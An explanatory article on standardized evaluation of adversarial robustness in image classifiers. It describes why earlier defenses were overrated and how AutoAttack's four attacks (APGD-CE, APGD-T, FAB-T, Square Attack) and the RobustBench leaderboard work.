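# AutoAttack and RobustBench: Standardized Testing of Adversarial Robustness

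## How robustness was measured before 2020, and why the figures were too high

Before 2020, researchers who proposed a defense against small image changes that fool classifiers usually chose and tuned the test attacks themselves, and the robustness they reported was often far too high. To address this problem, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, with no settings for the tester to adjust, intended as a minimum test for any new defense. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) addressed the same problem in *RobustBench*, which set out the rules for a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers mainly by their AutoAttack results.

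### Adversarial examples and threat models

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each color. It computes a score, called a logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within stated limits, so that the classifier gets it wrong. A person usually won't notice the change.

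The "stated limits" are part of the threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and which changes to the input are allowed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also includes the attacker's goal, which may be to cause any mistake or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). The main distinction in attacker knowledge is between white-box attacks, which use the model's internals, and black-box attacks, which use only its outputs. Defenses normally have to withstand white-box attacks, following an old principle of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works.

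The limit on an attacker's changes is usually a distance. If x is the original image and δ is the change, the classifier sees x + δ. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each pixel value may move by at most ε, the perturbation budget. Under the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of δ (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) may be at most ε, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or all of them slightly. Researchers call the set of images within this distance a "ball" around x. For CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small color photographs in ten classes, the usual budgets are 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ budget, about 0.031, lets the attacker move each value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

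Clean accuracy is the percentage of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage that it labels correctly under every allowed change, so an image counts as an error if even one allowed change makes the classifier mislabel it.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is very hard to compute because it depends on how a model classifies every allowed variation of each image. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Even if each could change only in whole brightness steps, a budget of 8 would allow up to 17 values per number, and the count of possible images would have about 3,780 digits. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that checking even simple properties of networks built from ReLUs (units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero) is NP-complete, which means that no known method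 avoids explosive growth in running time in the worst case. A naive solver has to check every combination of units being on or off, which gives 2ⁿ cases for n units.

Testers run an attack, a procedure that searches for a change that makes the model misclassify the image, and count the images on which it fails. Finding an adversarial example proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed attack may have missed one that exists. The result is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and weaker attacks tend to overestimate robustness more.

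Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right before any attack. Attack A fools it on 30 of the 90, which leaves 60% robust accuracy. Attack B fools it on 25, which leaves 65%. If 15 images fall to both attacks, then 40 different images have fallen to at least one, and the right figure to report is 50%. An author who ran only attack B would have claimed 15 points too many. The 50% is itself only a bound, since a third attack might find examples that A and B both missed. In symbols, the tester should report the average over images of the worst result for each image,

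mean over x of [ min over attacks a of correct(a(x)) ],

where correct is 1 if the classifier withstands the attack and 0 if it does not. Taking each attack's average first and then choosing the lowest average would have given 60%.

For very small networks, researchers can calculate how much an attack misses. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, computed exact robust accuracy for several classifiers of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. At a budget of 0.1, one network's true error under attack was 4.38%, and a strong standard attack found an error of 4.11%. A network of the same design, trained for and tested at a budget of 0.4, had a true error of 48.98%, but the attack found an error of only 39.22%. A report based on the attack would have given the second network about 61% robust accuracy when it had 51%. Exact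 computation is usually infeasible for larger networks. Certification methods can prove that some images are safe, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, but that bound is often far below the true value, especially for networks not trained with certification in mind.

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues defined a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between its loss under the worst allowed changes to the input and its loss under that attack. A developer can improve a reported score by making the model more robust or more obscure, and the score alone does not distinguish the two.

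### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard attack Tjeng and colleagues used was projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on the same machinery that trains neural networks. A loss function L measures how badly the classifier does on an image with correct label y, and its gradient with respect to the image shows which way to push each pixel to make the loss grow. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss, whereas the attacker leaves the network alone and adjusts the image to raise it. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the update from step t to step t + 1 is

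x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ).

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient, and sign keeps only its direction for each pixel, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by the step size α. The projection Π returns any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the nearest allowed value. The attacker usually starts from a random point inside the ball and may restart several times. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of size ε.

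*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) shows how much these choices matter. It reports results for a CIFAR-10 model trained and tested at ε = 8/255, with a clean accuracy of 87.3%. The same model's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by at least ten percentage points.

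That model came from adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples generated during training. Ordinary training looks for network weights θ with a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training instead solves

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over the data. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images to approximate the inner maximum, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images. The choice of attack matters here too. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at large budgets, the network learned to handle FGSM's narrow range of examples and showed no robustness to PGD.

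Madry et al. had a reason to trust projected gradient descent (PGD). They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they conceded that isolated, stronger examples might exist. Their evidence came from their own networks, where gradients helped attacks find adversarial examples, which was not the case for many later defenses.

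### Gradient masking, BPDA and EOT

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist. For example, a defense might round every pixel to one of a few levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays where it started. But a somewhat larger change, still within the budget, can push many pixels over a rounding threshold and change the model's prediction.

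In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defense's design, and they identified three causes. Rounding and similar operations "shatter" the gradient, leaving it missing or wrong. Randomness in the model makes any single gradient unreliable. A defense that runs a long loop before producing an output acts like an extremely deep network, in which gradients can vanish or explode.

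Their method for attacking defenses with shattered gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces the component that blocks gradients with a smooth stand-in when computing them. Suppose a defense cleans the image with a function g and then applies a classifier f, giving f(g(x)). Since g is supposed to leave the image nearly unchanged, the attacker can compute the output with the real g but treat its slope as 1 when computing the gradient. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but the errors matter little over many steps. If g changes the image more drastically, the attacker uses another smooth function that resembles it. The stand-in should be used only for the gradient, because using it in the forward computation as well made the attack much weaker or useless against the defenses where they tried it.

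For randomness the repair is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over the model's randomness. If the defense applies a random transformation t to each image, the attacker aims at the average output and uses the identity

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))],

which says that the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients. At each step the attacker samples several transformations, computes a gradient for each and takes the mean. Against one defense that randomly switched off parts of the network, ten samples per step were enough to bring accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031. Defenses with a long loop usually gave way to BPDA, or to a change of variables that lets the attacker avoid differentiating through the loop.

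### The re-tests of 2018

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on the defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They tested the nine whose papers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, including one method for detecting adversarial examples that its authors had not offered as a defense. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. By the study's own count, the attacks circumvented six of the seven completely within each paper's threat model, and partially circumvented Defense-GAN, an MNIST defense that kept 55% accuracy. The table gives the results for which the study also reported the original figure.

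| Defense | Dataset and norm | Original evaluation | Attack by Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (each pixel becomes a row of ones and zeros) | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend (a generative model cleans the image) | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 32.8% | 0.0% |
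| Image transformations, strongest version | ImageNet, ℓ2 | over 60% | 0% |

The second row is the strongest evidence against the defense. Adversarial training alone kept about 50% accuracy at the same budget, so adding thermometer encoding had made the model less robust even though its reported score rose to 80%. The developers had trained and tested the model with a specialized attack that was too weak. Their own results showed a sign of this, since adversarial examples made on a different model cut accuracy to 67%, lower than the white-box attack did, even though the white-box attack had more information and should have done at least as well.

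The two defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a closely related method. Athalye and colleagues could not lower the robustness of either below what had been claimed.

Their attacks needed skill and a close reading of each defense, but evaluations also commonly failed for simpler reasons. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained networks to give similar logits to a clean image and its adversarial version. They reported that accuracy under white-box PGD rose from 1.5% to 27.9% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Mosbach and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that two variants of the method distorted the loss surface, which hindered PGD without making the model robust, and that the original method did not improve drastically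 on adversarial training alone. To find the adversarial examples that PGD missed with its default settings, they had to try many combinations of settings and restart the attack many times.

### The 2019 guidelines and the position in early 2020

In February 2019, Carlini and colleagues collected such lessons into a set of guidelines. The group included developers of both the best-known attacks and the most durable defense. They mainly called for adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defense with full knowledge of how it works. They argued that running existing attacks with default settings was not enough, because their designers had tuned them on earlier defenses.

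The guidelines also listed practical checks. Many-step attacks should succeed more often than single-step ones, and white-box attacks more often than black-box ones. Doubling the number of steps should not produce more adversarial examples; if it does, the original attack had not converged. Every defense should fail when the perturbation budget is large enough. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, for instance, an attacker can turn any image solid gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Yet Mądry and colleagues had found a paper reporting 70% accuracy at 0.7. Testers should also try at least one attack that uses no gradients, because gradient masking cannot disrupt such an attack in the same way.

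These checks can expose a bad evaluation, but passing them does not establish a good one. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that a completely ineffective defense could satisfy every item and that some of the strongest defenses did not. The guidelines also left testing to the researchers who had proposed the defense, and they were the least likely to do it well. An attack that fails because its step size is wrong looks much like one that fails because the defense is strong, and researchers who have spent months on a defense will be inclined to believe it is strong. Independent checks were scarce and slow. Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-evaluated existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones, and Athalye and colleagues had spent five times longer rebuilding the ICLR defenses than attacking them. The RobustML website collected claims and refutations, but it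 ran no attacks of its own and depended on volunteers.

In early 2020, most papers still used PGD or a weaker attack, and each author chose the step size, number of steps, restarts and loss. Two defenses with the same reported robust accuracy might therefore have been tested against attacks of very different strength. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could end up with a poor evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues showed the same year that better attacks broke many defenses whose authors had attempted adaptive attacks. Croce and Hein thought the field lacked a test that worked reliably without being retuned for every new defense.

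## AutoAttack, March 2020: four attacks that need no tuning

PGD was cheap and familiar, and in many cases it worked. Croce and Hein kept it as the core of AutoAttack but changed how it chooses its steps and what it tries to maximize. They then added two existing attacks that search in quite different ways. The standard version runs four attacks in this order:

- APGD-CE, a version of PGD that sets its own step size and maximizes the usual cross-entropy loss
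- APGD-T, the same algorithm with a new loss, aimed at one wrong class after another
- FAB-T, which looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake
- Square Attack, which changes random squares of the image and uses no gradients

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

### Auto-PGD

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and its results depend heavily on that choice. On a CIFAR-10 defense by Mustafa and colleagues, PGD left 17.0% robust accuracy with a step size of ε/10 but only 4.4% with 2ε. On a defense by Chan and colleagues, the same change weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy from 1.9% to 9.7%. A tester who used either step size for both defenses would have overestimated the robustness of one of them.

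Croce and Hein found two further faults in PGD. First, it takes the same initial steps whether its budget is 20 iterations or 1,000. In their tests the loss stopped rising after a few iterations unless the steps were extremely small, and those small steps did not improve the results. The number of iterations is therefore a poor guide to an attack's strength. Second, PGD continues in the same way whether the loss is rising, stuck or bouncing back and forth.

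Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with very large steps, which let it explore the whole ball, and shortens them when progress slows. With step size α, its update under the ℓ∞ norm is

z = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + 0.75 · (z − x⁽ᵗ⁾) + 0.25 · (x⁽ᵗ⁾ − x⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾) ).

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second line takes three quarters of that step and adds a quarter of the previous move as momentum. Under ℓ2, APGD divides the gradient by its length instead of taking its sign.

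The first step size is 2ε, enough to move a pixel value from one edge of the allowed range to the other. APGD uses momentum to dampen the swings that such large steps would cause. Suppose ε is 8 brightness steps and a pixel has just moved from its original value to the upper limit, +8. If the gradient now points down, an ordinary step of 16 would take the pixel to −8. APGD takes three quarters of that move (−12) and adds a quarter of the previous one (+2), so the pixel lands at −2.

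APGD reviews the step size at checkpoints, which it places at fixed fractions of the budget. The first fractions are p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 0.22, and the rest follow from

pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max(pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06).

Each interval is thus 0.03 shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 0.06. For 100 iterations the intervals are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6, which puts the checkpoints at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

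1. Fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint increased the loss. (The paper calls this threshold ρ.)
2. APGD did not reduce the step size at the last checkpoint, and the best loss so far has not improved since then.

At iteration 22, for example, APGD keeps its step size under the first condition only if at least 17 of the 22 updates raised the loss. The second condition detects cycles. An attack that repeatedly made three small gains and then lost them all in one bad step would pass the first test, because three quarters of its updates would raise the loss, but it would make no overall progress.

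Whenever APGD halves the step size, it also returns to the point with the highest loss found so far. Smaller steps search only the area around the starting point, so it makes sense to start from the best point available. Halving at all eight checkpoints would reduce the step size from 2ε to ε/128 for the final iteration.

### How much better APGD is than PGD

Croce and Hein first compared APGD with PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 models from Mądry and colleagues and from TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. They gave PGD the same momentum as APGD and ran it for 1,000 iterations at each of seven step sizes from 2ε to ε/100. They ran APGD with budgets of 25 to 1,000 iterations. APGD reached a higher loss than PGD at every budget, and almost always a lower robust accuracy. With a larger budget, its loss rose more slowly at first, because it explored for longer, but ended higher. PGD's loss levelled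 off lower at every step size.

A broader comparison covered 43 models from published defenses against ℓ∞ attacks. PGD ran in six versions, with and without momentum and at three step sizes, and every method had 100 iterations and five restarts. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD beat the best of the six versions on 32 of the 43 models. This was a demanding standard, since a PGD user would have to run all six versions to find the best one for each model. On average, though, the difference was small: APGD left 54.00% robust accuracy, and the PGD version that most often came first left 54.84%.

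APGD mostly did worse than PGD on models where PGD did best with the extreme step size of 2ε. On a defense by Zhang and Wang, PGD left 57.3% robust accuracy at that step size and about 67% at the smaller ones, while APGD left 62.0%. Croce and Hein thought such defenses probably distort the loss so badly that gradients help little, and that PGD with huge steps then works as a kind of informed random search. On most other models, those huge steps did much worse than smaller ones. The full AutoAttack reduced the Zhang and Wang model's robust accuracy to 36.6%, far below what any step size achieved with cross-entropy.

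### Why cross-entropy can fail

Cross-entropy is the standard loss for training classifiers, and most PGD attacks maximize it. The classifier first turns its logits z into probabilities,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

and the loss is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. The gradient with respect to the image is

∇ₓ CE = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓ z_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇ₓ zᵢ.

If the classifier is almost certain of the right answer, p_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term in the gradient is close to 0. PGD under ℓ∞ uses only the gradient's sign, so it can still work with a tiny gradient. But computers usually do these calculations in single precision, which can round extremely small numbers to zero. If the whole gradient is rounded to zero, its sign is also zero and the attack doesn't move.

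A model can end up in this state without being any more robust. For example, suppose a classifier with three classes outputs logits of 5, 3 and 1, where the first class is correct. The probability of the correct class is about 0.87, and the three logit gradients have weights of −0.133, 0.117 and 0.016. Multiplying every logit by 100 does not change the classifier's answer for any image, so its adversarial examples stay the same. But the probability of the second class falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, far below the smallest number that single precision can hold, and all three weights become zero.

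Croce and Hein tested this on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 iterations of PGD on 1,000 test images at ε = 0.031, first on the original model and then on copies with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. On the original model, almost every entry in the gradient was zero and PGD was largely ineffective. Dividing the logits alone made PGD's estimate of robustness much more accurate.

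The error can be large. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, ran a similar test on a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues. Under PGD with cross-entropy, the network's robust accuracy was 90.2% at each of two step sizes. After they divided the logits by a million, it fell to 12.9% at the smaller step size and 2.5% at the larger one.

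### The difference of logits ratio

The CW loss, which Carlini and Wagner proposed in 2017, was already in use as an alternative. It is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class, so it is positive exactly when the classifier makes a mistake. But it still scales with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradients too.

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss removes the scale by dividing one difference between logits by another:

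DLR = −( z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ ) / ( z_π₁ − z_π₃ ).

Here z_π₁ is the highest logit and z_π₃ the third highest. With logits of 5, 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100), which is also −0.5. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the loss either, because both differences stay the same.

While the classifier is right, the loss lies between −1 and 0. If the attack changes the logits to 3.5, 4 and 1, the classifier picks the second class and the loss becomes −(3.5 − 4)/(4 − 1), or about +0.17. The denominator also affects which changes increase the loss. If the third logit rose from 1 to 3 while the others stayed at 5 and 3, the loss would fall from −0.5 to −1. The attack can therefore increase the loss by raising one wrong class's logit to the level of the correct one's while keeping the third low.

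Averaged over the same 43 models, APGD left 54.00% robust accuracy with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the CW loss and 48.53% with DLR. The choice of loss mattered more than the step size rule, but almost all of the gain from changing the loss came from a few models. On the network by Pang and colleagues, APGD left 85.6% with cross-entropy and 0.5% with DLR. On the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, cross-entropy was the better choice, leaving 44.6% compared with 46.0% for DLR. DLR's main advantage over the CW loss was that it failed less badly. Across all versions of PGD and APGD, the CW loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model and never more than 5 points better.

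AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR that pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class t:

Targeted DLR = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z_π₁ − (z_π₃ + z_π₄)/2 ).

The denominator has to change because the original one would equal the numerator if t were the class with the third-highest logit. The loss would then be −1 whatever the attack did, and there would be no gradient to follow. Averaging the third- and fourth-highest logits avoids this, but requires at least four classes. With logits of 5, 3, 1 and −1, the denominator is 5, and the loss is −0.4 when t is the class with the second-highest logit and −0.8 when it is the class with the third-highest.

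APGD-T makes one run for each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and nine of the 999 on ImageNet. Any misclassification counts as a success, even if the model doesn't predict the target class.

Nine targeted runs, each aimed at a different class, beat five untargeted runs from different starting points in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet. On a defense by Kim and Wang, targeting lowered the measured robust accuracy from 48.4% to 35.9%. MNIST was the exception, but Square Attack was stronger than both forms there. Croce and Hein left APGD-CE untargeted because most researchers use cross-entropy that way and because it gave the best results on randomized models.

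### FAB: the smallest change that works

PGD and APGD search inside the ball for an input that the model misclassifies. FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the tester then checks whether that change is within ε.

It starts by pretending that the classifier is linear. Near the current image, FAB uses the gradients to approximate each logit as a straight-line function of the pixel values. The boundary between the correct class c and another class l, where their logits are equal, then becomes a flat surface (a hyperplane). Under ℓ∞ the distance to it is

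d = |z_l − z_c| / ‖∇ₓ z_l − ∇ₓ z_c‖₁,

where the denominator is the sum of the absolute values in the difference of the two gradients. If the correct class leads by 2 and this sum is 100, then moving every pixel value by 0.02 in the right direction should make the two logits equal. Multiplying the logits by 100 turns the calculation into 200 divided by 10,000, which is still 0.02. FAB is therefore unaffected by the scale of the logits, and it has no step size to choose, because the distance determines how far to move. On the network by Pang and colleagues, where PGD had left 90.2%, Croce and Hein found that FAB left 0.3% with no rescaling at all.

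The original form of FAB calculates the nearest decision boundary as if the network were linear, then moves there while keeping every pixel value within the valid range. Real networks are not linear, so it usually has to repeat the calculation from the new point. An older attack, DeepFool, works in much the same way, but it stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image and tends to end up further from the original than necessary.

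To pull the search back towards the original image, FAB projects that image onto the same flat surface and mixes some of the resulting point into each step. In the CIFAR-10 tests, this point had a weight of at most 10%. When FAB finds an adversarial example, it records the example, moves 10% of the way back towards the original and continues from there. Over many iterations, it follows the boundary towards the point closest to the original. Finally, it searches briefly along the line between the best example and the original to remove any excess distance.

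One run of FAB gives robust accuracy for every value of ε, because the tester can compare the size of each change it finds with any budget. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and five budgets, PGD with 100 restarts took 31,900 seconds and FAB with 100 restarts took 12,093. This advantage matters less in AutoAttack, which tests one budget at a time. FAB is useful there because it needs neither a step size nor cross-entropy. However, it depends on gradients pointing in a useful direction and can fail completely when they do not.

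The original form also needs the gradient of every logit in every iteration, which takes a lot of computation with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. AutoAttack uses the targeted version, FAB-T, which considers only the boundary between the correct class and one chosen wrong class, so each iteration needs a single gradient however many classes there are. Like APGD-T, it runs once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.

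### Square Attack: random search

Square Attack is a black-box attack that uses only the classifier's scores. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) builds it on random search, a method from the 1960s that makes a random change and keeps it only if the result improves. A change is an improvement if it lowers the difference between the correct class's score and the highest wrong score. The attack succeeds when the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score falls below zero.

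Under ℓ∞ it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each color channel by either +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each color channel, add either +2ε or −2ε to the whole square.
3. Return any value that has left the ball to the nearest allowed value.
4. Query the classifier and keep the change only if the margin has shrunk.
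5. Repeat from step 2, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

The shift of 2ε keeps every pixel at one of its two extremes. A value at −ε moves to +ε. A value already at +ε would move to +3ε, but step 3 brings it back to +ε. Pixels close to pure black or white have less room to change. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose the extremes because successful ℓ∞ changes usually use the full budget on every pixel. Under ℓ2, where pixels share one budget, the attack erases the change in one square and uses the freed budget in another.

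Squares suit image classifiers because many of them scan the picture with small square filters, and a square contains the largest number of complete filter positions for a given number of changed pixels. On an ordinary ImageNet model, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed 73 queries on average with squares of uniform color, and 401 with the same number of pixels scattered at random and changed independently. Both versions fooled the model on every image, but using fewer queries matters when the number of queries is limited.

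Gradient masking doesn't directly affect Square Attack, which never calculates a gradient. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried it on the two variants of logit pairing that had defeated ordinary PGD. On MNIST, one variant kept 62.4% accuracy against a single run of PGD, 4.1% against PGD with 10,000 restarts, and 6.1% against one run of Square Attack with 20,000 queries. The other kept 70.6% against one run of PGD, 5.0% against 10,000 restarts, and 2.6% against Square Attack.

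### Running the four together

The table gives the standard budget. The last column counts forward and backward passes through the network for an image that survives every attack. Each APGD iteration takes two passes, each FAB-T iteration takes three, and each Square Attack query takes one.

| Attack | Runs per image | Length of each run | Approximate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 1 | 100 iterations | 200 |
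| APGD-T | 9 (one per target class) | 100 iterations | 1,800 |
| FAB-T | 9 (one per target class) | 100 iterations | 2,700 |
| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

AutoAttack first discards the images that the model already misclassifies, then gives the rest to APGD-CE. Each later attack receives only the images on which all earlier attacks failed. In a log of a standard run on Hugging Face, the model classified 93.27% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so APGD-CE received 9,327 images in 37 batches. It fooled the model on 53 of the 256 images in the first batch.

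This shortcut doesn't change the worst-case result for each image if the model always gives the same output for the same input.

Three CIFAR-10 models from Croce and Hein show why the attacks need to differ. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly. The budget was 8/255 for the first model and 0.031 for the other two.

| Model | No attack | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
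|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.40 |

On the first model, the three gradient-based attacks give robust accuracies within half a point of each other, and Square Attack is clearly the weakest. Any one of the gradient-based attacks alone would have given nearly the right robust accuracy.

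The Atzmon model is the one with badly scaled logits. APGD-CE barely reduced its accuracy, and a tester who used only that attack would have ranked it the most robust model in the table by a wide margin. The two attacks that are unaffected by logit scale reduced its accuracy to about 41%. Even Square Attack, which uses no gradients, came within eight percentage points of the final result.

The Xiao model fails in a different way. Its layers keep only their largest values and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can make the output jump. FAB-T's straight-line approximation failed here, and the attack did not fool the model on any image. APGD-T left the model with 32.34% accuracy. Square Attack did best, leaving 20.44%. The four attacks combined left 18.50%, so the others broke some images that Square Attack missed. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten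 restarts, it left 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, so the standard result for this model was probably about ten points too high.

No single attack was reliable on its own across all the deterministic models tested. In their worst cases, APGD-CE left robust accuracy 89 points higher than the best attack did, Square Attack 70 points and FAB-T 59 points. APGD-T was the most reliable. Its largest gap was just under 12 points, on the Xiao model.

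### What the extra attacks cost

*Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured what each attack contributes. The study ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for three robust models from RobustBench and a fourth model that relies on obfuscated gradients. The table shows the ℓ∞ results for one of the robust models and the fourth model, without random starting points. Each row adds an attack to those above it.

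| Attacks | Robust model: success rate | Robust model: time | Obfuscated model: success rate | Obfuscated model: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 28.6% | 74 s | 64.3% | 22 s |
| + APGD-T | 32.2% | 556 s | 75.6% | 193 s |
| + FAB-T | 32.2% | 1,258 s | 75.6% | 359 s |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 2,449 s | 86.5% | 672 s |

On the robust model, FAB-T and Square Attack took more than three quarters of the running time and found no new adversarial examples. A full run over 10,000 test images would take nearly seven hours on the same graphics card. The largest of the robust models, a vision transformer, needed about 6,000 seconds for 1,000 images. AutoAttack takes longer on more robust models because more images remain for the slower later stages.

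Melis and colleagues concluded that the last two attacks are not worth running on models that do not obfuscate gradients. On their fourth model, though, Square Attack raised the success rate by almost 11 points. A tester doesn't know in advance whether a new defense obfuscates gradients, and finding out is one purpose of the test. A researcher comparing many versions of an ordinary adversarially trained network can reasonably use the first two attacks during development and all four for the final result. FAB-T is harder to justify than Square Attack on this evidence, since it added at most a tenth of a point on any of the four models. But four models are a small sample, and FAB-T had been the strongest of the four attacks on the Atzmon model.

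### Models with random outputs

Croce and Hein made a separate version of AutoAttack for models with built-in randomness. At each step, APGD averages 20 gradients, following the EOT method. It uses the untargeted forms of the cross-entropy and DLR losses. Square Attack keeps a change only if it improves the average over 20 queries, and it stops after 1,000 iterations to limit computation.

This version omits FAB because FAB is designed to find images almost exactly on the decision boundary, where a little randomness can make the classifier correct again. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class even after the first mistake, so its images are more likely to fool the model again.

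To score a randomized model, Croce and Hein classified the same adversarial images five times. For each image, they used the attack that had succeeded most often, and they reported the average accuracy. On a randomized ensemble by Wang and colleagues, APGD reduced accuracy to 48.8% with cross-entropy and 49.4% with DLR. Using the better attack for each image reduced it to 45.6%.

The public code doesn't account for randomness as well as this procedure does. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *AutoAttackFix* that the code decides whether an attack has succeeded from a single evaluation. An image that the model happens to misclassify once can therefore count as broken, and the code then skips the remaining attacks, which might have found a change that works more consistently. They published a modified version that selects images differently.

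### In what sense AutoAttack is parameter-free

In the title of the AutoAttack paper, "parameter-free" means that the tester doesn't set the attacks' parameters. The attacks do have many parameters, but Croce and Hein used the same values for every dataset, model and norm. APGD alone has its momentum of 0.75, its threshold ρ, its first step size and the numbers that determine its checkpoints. A modified copy of the code on Hugging Face hard-codes several of the attacks' constants, including ρ = 0.75, 100 iterations for FAB and 5,000 queries for Square Attack. The user supplies the model, the images, the norm and ε, and chooses between the standard and randomized versions.

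AutoAttack's fixed settings are not always the best ones. One of them sets the share of the image that Square Attack's first squares cover. Andriushchenko and colleagues used 5% for ImageNet under ℓ∞, 30% for the logit pairing models and 80% for robust MNIST models, while AutoAttack uses 80% in every case. On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, the squares start at 29 pixels across and shrink to 4 by the end. The shrinking schedule was designed for 10,000 queries, but AutoAttack stops halfway through it.

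AutoAttack's budget could also be more efficient. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* later reported lower robust accuracy with about a tenth of the iterations that existing methods used.

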